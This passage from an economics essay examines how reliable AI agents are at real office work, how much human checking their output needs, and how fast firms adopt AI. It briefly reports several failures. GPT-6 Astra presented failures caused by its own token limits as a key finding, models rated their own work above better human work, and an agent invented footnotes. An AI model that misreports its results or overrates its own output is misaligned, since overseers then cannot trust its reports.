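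Low success rates also raise the cost of each acceptable deliverable. The evaluators capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every project had reached the cap, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with $600 for the average freelancer. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished under the cap, but a buyer would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable deliverables among the 240.

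Judging whether a model has finished a project takes skill. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking render made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. An automated judge, calibrated on earlier models, accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Automated judges' scores may therefore be much too high for new models, even when they rank the models correctly.

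The index probably understates what models can do in an ordinary office. Many of its projects require 3D modelling, animation or sound, which accountants and lawyers rarely work on. This would explain part of the gap between 15.8 percent on the index and parity on GDPval. Another part comes from the freelance projects being whole commissions, often with several files that have to fit together.

### How long a task can be

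METR measures ability by the length of the tasks that an agent can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

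*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, rather than how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

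A model with a 50 percent success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More copies would have helped only with the tasks that had mixed results.

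In May 2026, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model had presumably come close to that limit or passed it. The models of December 2026 are stronger, so any exact horizon for them would be mostly guesswork.

The steepness *b* affects whether automation comes suddenly or gradually. Suppose a new model doubles the horizon. If *b* is 3, success on tasks as long as the old horizon jumps from 50 to 89 percent, and firms can hand over a whole class of work almost at once. If *b* is 0.5, success rises only to 59 percent, and the gains on shorter and longer tasks are similarly modest. Success clearly declines with length on METR's software tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index it did not fall as the freelancer's time increased. The agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional,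 such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, yet finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that take a professional hours. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which office jobs a model could do.

METR also cautions that an eight-hour horizon represents less than eight hours of work for an employee who knows the project, because METR times people who have never seen it before. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks part of it.

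Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, which could reduce a five-hour horizon to three minutes. Models have since become much better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

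### A trial at one employer

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho also tested AI agents on three of his own work tasks. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the site's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data, but after about forty comments the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The ChatGPT Atlas browser copied an article into Substack but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho put the chance that AI could do each task by the end of 2026 at only 5 to 10 percent. He expected that chance to reach 50 percent between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

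In October, Epoch AI turned the idea into a regular test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt per task and no human help. Graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees, broken into a list of requirements. A score of 100 percent means Epoch AI could hand the task over.

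The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of that work. The score also doesn't mean AI could do 65 percent of the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. When asked to run a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still put too much information into a chart.

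The second round used newer models, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which limits how far copies can correct each other.

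If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points within weeks, while OpenAI's gained nothing. A fixed model might still gain that much through further post-training, but a firm could not count on it.

The result that no model passed any task understates what models can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks from the test once models can do them. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. The employee standard is also high, and many firms pay for contractor-quality work. Models had only one attempt, so they never received the corrections a new employee would. A firm with a fixed model would have years to write those corrections down. However, 11 tasks from one research organisation are a tiny sample of office work.

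Other tests rank the same two models differently. GDPx, from the analysts at SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields where a better model is worth a lot of money, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its doing badly at software engineering, and calls Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. An employer therefore has to try the models on a particular job to find out which can do it.

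### Briefs, context and guesses

Most tests specify exactly what the model should do, but real work often includes deciding what to do. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work in 50 simulated environments, includes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax exclusion of up to $250,000. It did not mention that she would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. A good adviser would have warned her, but a test that graded only the answer to her question would have passed the agent. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the example is convincing on its own.

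An open-ended request can also make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers, and it produced a video he placed near the level of a human expert. He considers the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though it still falls well behind in some important areas. His request let the model choose something it was good at, which GPT-5.5 could not do when the client wanted a floor plan of a particular bathroom.

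Missing context does less harm if a model admits when it doesn't know something. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test of this called AA-Omniscience. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 60 percent and the other 5 percent. The first model gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while the second gives 2 wrong answers and declines 38 times. The second model would be much easier to use in a long task, because a person could supply the missing facts before the model built on wrong ones.

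### How errors add up over a long job

If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *s*, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of finishing is

*s*^*n*

An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would finish a 20-step job 67 percent of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). To finish 90 percent of such jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

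The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it instead notices a share *r* of its errors and retries each of those steps once, its chance of getting past a step rises from *s* to *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* × *s*. The table shows the effect when *r* is 80 percent, a value chosen for illustration.

| Success per step | 20 steps, no repair | 20 steps, with repair | 100 steps, no repair | 100 steps, with repair |
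|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 79% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 98% | 67% | 92% | 13% | 65% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 37% | 81% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.6% | 90% | 98% |

An agent can correct a mistake if it can detect and reverse it. For example, a coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. But GPT-6 Astra did not recognise its token limit as a mistake, so it did not fix it and carried the error into its conclusions. Noticing a mistake also doesn't help if the agent has already sent a payment or published a post.

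The formula can also underestimate how often models finish jobs, because errors tend to cluster. If 98 percent of steps succeed and all the failures come from the 2 percent of jobs that the model doesn't understand at all, it finishes 98 percent of jobs, however many steps they have. Real agents fall somewhere between the formula and this example. GPT-5, for instance, always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

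The video game *Slay the Spire* shows how much the room for mistakes matters. A player makes a long series of choices, and at the basic difficulty one bad choice rarely loses the game. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at that level. At the hardest difficulty, where mistakes do more damage, it won 17 percent, while the best human players win an estimated 85 percent.

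### Which work models finish, and which they don't

Today's models can usually finish a task alone when the brief is complete, they have the files they need, and errors show up quickly. Routine charts, many programming and data-analysis jobs, and many standard documents fit this description. Success still isn't certain, and the open-weight models in Epoch AI's October test struggled even with well-defined tasks, so a firm that picks the cheapest copies may get a much lower success rate.

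For a larger group of tasks, the model produces a useful draft, but a person has to find and correct what is wrong or missing. These tasks include research reports, interactive data tools, and advice that depends on a client's circumstances. If only finished work counts, *p* may be close to zero for them, but the drafts can still save time if correcting them is faster than starting from scratch.

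Models still fail most freelance commissions that combine design, 3D modelling, animation or sound. They are also unreliable at designing informative experiments, interpreting the results, and completing long tasks in which a hidden mistake cannot be undone.

A single success rate for the whole economy would therefore be misleading. Fifty million worker-equivalents would finish 45 million days' worth of work per day at a 90 percent success rate, but only 8 million at about 16 percent, Fable 5's rate on freelance projects. The 90 percent rate is plausible only for well-specified tasks. A firm that wants to reach it on more of its work has to write better briefs, supply missing context and build in ways to catch mistakes.

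## Work out how much human checking the work needs

When a model is unreliable, someone has to check its output before a company can use it. Companies can buy chips much faster than they can find people able to judge the work. If most output needs checking, the amount of useful work AI can do may be limited less by the number of copies than by oversight capacity, the amount of output people can check in a given time.

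### What an accepted result costs

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and checking a copy's attempt takes 10. If an attempt fails, a copy tries again and the person checks again. With a success rate of *p*, a good result takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the person spends

10 ÷ *p* minutes

on each one. That is 20 minutes at a success rate of 50 percent and 67 minutes at 15 percent. The break-even point is one in six, where checking takes as long as doing the work.

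Someone who checks for eight hours gets through 48 outputs, however many copies are running. At a 50 percent success rate, 24 of them are good, three times what the person could have produced alone. If the person kept checking everything, even a model that never failed would raise this only to 48, six times what the person could have produced alone.

At that rate, firms would need 8.3 million full-time checkers for 50 million worker-equivalents. The United States alone has about 100 million knowledge workers, so there are enough people in total. But checking limits how much each of them can get done, and many know too little about a given job to check it.

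For other tasks, the break-even success rate is the time a check takes divided by the time the work takes. If we count only people's time, a 25-hour freelance project that takes an hour to check breaks even at 4 percent. A letter that takes 20 minutes to write and 10 minutes to check breaks even at 50 percent. *The Checking Problem* (2026) applies the same ratio to regulated firms. Using AI to extract fields from documents is worthwhile even if a person reviews every result, but using it for work that relies heavily on judgement isn't worthwhile when checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

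Rerunning failed attempts works less well if the copies keep failing on the same tasks. A firm can instead have the checker redo whatever fails, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes. The checker then spends an average of 10 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes per task, or 40 minutes at a 50 percent success rate. The break-even success rate is still one in six.

### Errors that slip through

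Human checkers also miss errors. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), an engineer describes an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting the change.

If a checker misses a share *m* of the failures, and each one costs H minutes of damage, a good result costs

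(10 + (1 − *p*) × *m* × H) ÷ *p* minutes

The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of failures slip through and that each does five hours of damage.

| Success rate | Minutes per good result, perfect checks | Good results per checker per day | Minutes per good result, a tenth of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 43 | 14 |
| 50% | 20 | 24 | 50 |
| 1 in 6 | 60 | 8 | 210 |
| 15% | 67 | 7 | 237 |

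At 50 percent, most of the saving is gone. People make mistakes in their own work too, so a fair comparison would also count the time those mistakes take, on top of the 60 minutes.

A better model may not reduce the number of undetected errors, because people check less when they expect fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long people should check. Suppose a checker has a 63 percent chance of finding an error in the first five minutes, and the same chance in each further five minutes if they haven't found it yet. If half of all outputs contain an error, and missing one wastes 300 minutes, the best checking time is 17 minutes per output. If only a tenth contain an error, the best time is 9 minutes. In both cases, one output in 60 goes out with an undetected error, because beyond that point another minute of checking saves less than a minute on average.

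The exact result depends on how quickly people find errors, and the paper notes that it fails under other assumptions. The paper predicts that, in practice, improving accuracy alone mainly saves time, while making output easier to verify, for example by including sources or tests, saves time and also lets fewer errors through. Firms could keep making output easier to verify even if the model never changed.

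### Trials with software developers

Early trials had conflicting results on whether AI saved time once people had dealt with its mistakes. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks from their real work, on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

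Checking may not have been the only cause. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, including the projects' size and high quality standards. The tools, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor, are now several generations old, but the finding that people can misjudge even whether AI saves them time is less dated.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before now needed 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits needed 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

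METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The withheld tasks were probably ones where developers expected such savings, which supports METR's suspicion that the estimates are too low.

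Users report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

### Where the extra code goes

Developers can write code faster without their firm finishing more software. In most firms, a developer submits each set of changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed this process at 718 firms and used differences in when the firms adopted AI to estimate its effects. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30 percent and the number of pull requests by 23 percent. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly,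 and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12 percent.

A November revision with data up to August 2026 found somewhat larger effects. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, pull requests rose 36 percent and finished tasks rose 14 percent, though the gain in finished tasks was only borderline significant. Approval took 56 percent longer. Firms shifted labour from coding, which fell 23 percent, to review, which rose 43 percent. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers seem to have been catching the extra mistakes. But these firms pay for software that analyses their engineering work, and may be more careful than most.

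The revision also estimates that software output will rise 58 percent by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its present pace, but will rise 341 percent if review speeds up as much as coding does. New hires would take time to speed up review, because people who already knew the code did 83 percent of the reviews.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of saved changes by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The paper's estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, and a value that low means extra code does little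 good without more human work.

Review is only one of the things holding software back, since faster checking would not help with apps that nobody wants or can find. Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

Reviewers report strain. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Among those who could compare, 56 percent found it harder to keep up than before AI-assisted coding, and 22 percent found it easier. Also, 47 percent said their reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, while 19 percent said this happened less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

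Part of the extra work arises because authors submit code they haven't read. Reviewers used to go easier on colleagues whose code usually worked, but one reviewer now checks every change as closely as he would an intern's. An hour of AI work may therefore take longer to check than an hour of work by a trusted colleague.

There is less evidence outside software on how checking affects a whole firm's output. Most studies that Demirer and colleagues cite found gains of 15 to 50 percent, including some in customer support, law, consulting and writing, but they largely tested early chatbots and autocomplete. Checking could be harder in these fields because they have fewer automatic tests. For instance, a reviewer may have to work through a client's situation again to notice that tax advice leaves out an important deadline.

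### The economics of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this constraint. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power and knowledge push the first cost down. The second is

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ S

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for an error to show, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. Experience helps an expert judge sooner, though it also raises the wage. If one expert has twice the experience of another but earns three times as much, verification costs 50 percent more.

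In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI work counts as productive only if it is cheap to automate and people can afford to verify it. Processing routine invoices might qualify. A long-term business strategy might be cheap to generate but too expensive to verify, which would put it in what they call the "runaway risk zone". Firms still have a reason to use AI for such work if other people bear the cost of the errors.

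This argument applies fairly well if training runs stop growing, because more chips would keep making AI work cheaper without giving experts more time to check it. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that firms would now give to AI. But people who used the same model for years would learn where it fails, so they could check its work faster.

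The claim that verification limits growth is partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues classify any check a computer can perform, such as a software test, as execution, so only checks that need people count as verification. How much verification limits growth depends on how much human checking remains after firms have tried to avoid it.

### How firms can check less

One way to reduce human checking is to check only a random sample. If someone checks 300 outputs from a batch of 100,000 and finds no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the batch are wrong. At 10 minutes each, this takes 50 hours, or less than two seconds per output in the batch. But any errors in the unchecked outputs would remain, and there could be hundreds. Sampling is most useful when the success rate is very high and single errors do little harm. Using a fixed model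 would help, since a measured error rate stays valid as long as the work stays the same.

Checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong is more efficient than checking all of them. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs contain errors and the model marks 20 as doubtful, including 9 of the 10 with errors. At 10 minutes per output, checking only those 20 takes 200 minutes instead of 1,000 and misses one error. For this reason, *The Checking Problem* advises firms to ask vendors whether a tool can flag its likely errors and whether its citations can be traced. It also recommends running the same input three times, which costs almost nothing and shows whether the answers are stable, though a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

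Extra copies are very useful when a computer can verify the whole result, as with a formal proof, because people don't need to check each attempt. A partial test also helps. Suppose only 15 percent of attempts succeed and a person takes 10 minutes to check each one. If an automatic test rejects 80 percent of the failures and none of the successes, then 15 good and 17 bad attempts pass out of every 100. The success rate among the attempts a person checks rises to 47 percent, and the checking time per good result falls from 67 minutes to 21. The copies have to make 150 attempts to fill one checker's eight-hour day, so running many copies can make up for some of the model's unreliability.

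Firms can also skip the check when errors do little harm. If the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time and a 10-minute check finds every error, checking saves time only if an undetected error would waste more than 100 minutes. An error in a rough internal summary or a first prototype may waste much less. Catalini and colleagues point out that people could judge the results of the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds.

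### Can AI check AI?

Many firms already use AI to review AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47 percent said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In the earlier data from Chen and Stratton, about 80 percent of firms used some AI review, but AI wrote only 23 percent of review comments (*AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software*, Slashdot, 2026).

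The main difficulty is that reviewers can miss the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of mistakes independently, only 4 percent get past both. If they are copies of one model and miss the same mistakes, all 20 percent get past both, so the second review adds false confidence without catching anything more. Models also tend to favour their own output, as they did in Epoch AI's trial. A reviewer from another developer may miss somewhat different mistakes, but models trained on similar text probably still miss many of the same ones.

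AI reviewers can still save a lot of time if a person makes the final decision. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, at least 28 of which were bad. But if the accepted projects included all 15 good ones, a person could have found them by checking only those and skipping the other 197 or so.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 percent of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent thought it had made them faster. But those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. This doesn't show that AI fails to help, because overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to it. Respondents found AI most useful when organisations gave people time and support for review and moved some of the work back to authors. For example, authors can revise their code with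 an AI reviewer before a colleague sees it, so that more of the code the colleague checks is correct.

### Who pays for errors and who has to sign

Instead of having someone check every output, a company could insure against the damage from errors. If one output in 10,000 causes a $10,000 loss, the expected cost is $1 per output, much less than ten minutes of an expert's time. If one in 100 does, the expected cost is $100, and checking is probably cheaper. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete partly on their ability to guarantee results. A fixed model would give insurers a longer record on which to base prices. However, because all its copies share the same flaws, one newly discovered fault could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

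In the model by Catalini and colleagues, firms spend more on checking AI's work when they are liable for failures, and almost nothing when others bear the cost. Making firms liable would therefore reduce harm but also slow the use of AI in work that is hard to check.

In some sectors, a person is responsible for the work whatever the model's success rate. In US federal courts, lawyers have to sign their clients' filings and vouch that they made a reasonable inquiry. Licensed engineers generally approve structural designs, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, clinicians answer for diagnoses and most prescriptions, and judges answer for the sentences they pass. Software has fewer such duties, and practice varies widely. The Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of code, according to Newman and colleagues, while the company StrongDM forbids it for code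 its agents write.

Requiring a person to sign off on AI's work doesn't determine how long they spend checking it. A doctor could spend ten minutes or ten seconds on a prescription that AI has prepared, and the signature would look the same. If regulators want real checks, they have to limit how many cases one person approves or test whether reviewers catch errors. Either measure limits how much work the AI copies can contribute.

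## Allow for the time adoption takes

A model that finishes a job reliably and cheaply adds nothing at a firm that doesn't use it, so the next quantity is *a*, the share of suitable work done at firms that have adopted AI. Diffusion, the spread of a technology after it becomes available, has usually taken decades, mostly because people have to change how they work to benefit from a new tool.

### How factories took up electricity

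Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet in 1900, according to History News Network, there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. The economic historian Paul David explained why in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through belts that ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the belts short. When electricity arrived, they typically replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. The bigger gain came from unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

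But unit drive often required a new building, and the old one still worked. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes David, who blamed the delay on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Factories began to adopt unit drive in the 1920s. By then, electric motors and lighting had reached about half of their potential users, and productivity growth finally picked up.

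The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. David's *Computer and Dynamo* applied the lesson to computers, and David later defended the comparison against critics who thought computers and dynamos had little in common.

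A firm that gives every employee a chatbot is like the owner who replaced only the engine. The equivalent of unit drive might be an insurer that has agents handle claims from start to finish and sends people only the disputed ones. The insurer would have to rewrite its procedures, connect its old databases and retrain its staff, but it wouldn't need a new building. So AI could spread much faster than electric motors did, even if the obstacle is similar.

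### Getting a technology and using it fully

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, which rises steeply soon after adoption and then flattens. The lag varied widely. In a 2008 version of the paper, they estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships 25 years after their invention, while half of the countries had adopted them only after about a century. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another spread 4.3 years faster.

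*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure counts people within range of a network, whether or not they use it, so it mostly measures how fast companies put up antennas.

These averages are a poor guide to how long a firm in a rich country will take to adopt AI, because they include poor countries that got many technologies very late. Developers can now offer a new model in many countries on the same day, which removes most of this lag. But countries that get a technology at the same time may still use it to very different degrees. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries the gap between rich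 and poor countries in how soon they adopt technologies has narrowed, while the gap in how much they use them has widened.

### Why productivity may fall first

Even after a firm starts to reorganise, the gains may not show up in economic statistics for years. Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend one year redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90. If statisticians don't count the redesign as an investment, productivity appears to fall by 10 percent. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by 33 percent, although the firm makes only 20 percent more than it did before the redesign.

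Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of its graph. They adjusted US figures for unmeasured investment in computer hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004 and described the effect of AI-related investment as small but growing. Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, expect the same problem with generative AI, because firms are spending heavily on fitting it into their systems and much of this spending may go unmeasured.

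A J-curve could hide a moderate gain, but probably not a transformation. The gap between official and adjusted productivity grew from 11.3 to 15.9 percent over 13 years, so official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year. A rise in a rich country's growth rate from 2 to 4 percent would be visible even if statisticians missed three times that much.

### A small model of adoption

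Economists often describe diffusion with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that the economist Zvi Griliches used in 1957 to describe how US farmers switched to hybrid corn. In the notation used here, the share of suitable work in firms that have adopted AI is

*a*(*t*) = A ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where A is the final share, *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half of A, and *r* is the speed. At 10 percent of the final share, the exponential term equals 9, and at 90 percent it equals 1/9. It has to shrink by a factor of 81 in between, which takes

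ln 81 ÷ *r* ≈ 4.4 ÷ *r* years

That is 10 years when *r* is 0.44 and 29 years when *r* is 0.15. While few firms have adopted the technology, adoption grows by about 55 percent a year at the faster speed and about 16 percent at the slower one.

The table starts when adoption reaches 10 percent and assumes that every firm eventually adopts. It applies the shares to the rough estimate that US work equal to that of 26 million people would be worth automating.

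| Years after adoption reaches 10% | Share adopted, *r* = 0.44 | Work within reach | Share adopted, *r* = 0.15 | Work within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3 million people | 10% | 3 million people |
| 5 | 50% | 13 million | 19% | 5 million |
| 10 | 90% | 23 million | 33% | 9 million |
| 20 | almost 100% | 26 million | 69% | 18 million |

After ten years on the slow curve, only a third of the worthwhile work is in firms that use AI. Many of the copies the world's chips could run might then have no suitable work.

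The logistic curve works best for a yes-or-no decision such as planting hybrid corn. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that adoption doesn't follow this curve when measured by how intensively each adopter uses a technology. The final share is also hard to predict from early data, because curves with quite different endpoints look almost the same at first.

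### Will AI spread slowly or quickly?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another Princeton computer scientist, argue in their essays on AI as Normal Technology that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: developers improve models, companies build products on them, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

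Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to be slow even if it keeps advancing rapidly. Narayanan's World Bank presentation, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the timescale as decades. In May 2026, the two still expected slow effects on the labour market, as they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also doubt that faster work always produces more of what people want. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, for instance, the lawyers may be more productive without the courts settling any more disputes.

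One of their examples is the reasoning models in ChatGPT. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the first one, fewer than 1 percent of users chose a reasoning model on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select the reasoning mode automatically. This change to the product removed an obstacle to use without requiring people to learn anything, and companies could keep making such improvements even if the models stopped changing.

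There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting it faster than most technologies in history, and cites ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that those were curious early users, and that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. Even so, doubling its users in about a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.7 early on the curve, well above the fast case in the table. But that rate is for people taking up a chatbot, which is much easier than reorganising a firm.

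Users also don't need new machines, since AI runs on the computers and phones they already have. Even a fixed model should keep getting cheaper to use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it feels dramatically faster because people have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear about it. With the early internet, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the idea.

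AI can do some of its own installation, which may be its most important difference from electricity. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write software that connects two old databases, clean up inconsistent records, and draft new procedures. If that work is most of what keeps a firm from adopting AI, adoption could become much cheaper. So far, though, AI companies have also needed people to help their customers. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. An agent also can't change a licensing law or decide which employee is responsible when it makes a mistake.

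New firms can avoid much of the reorganisation because they have no old procedures to replace. Tawil notes that competition from such firms could force established ones to move faster. This competition could arrive quickly in software or marketing, where a start-up needs few approvals. It would take longer in hospitals and banks, which need licences, and in public agencies, which usually have no competitors.

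### Trying a tool and reorganising around it

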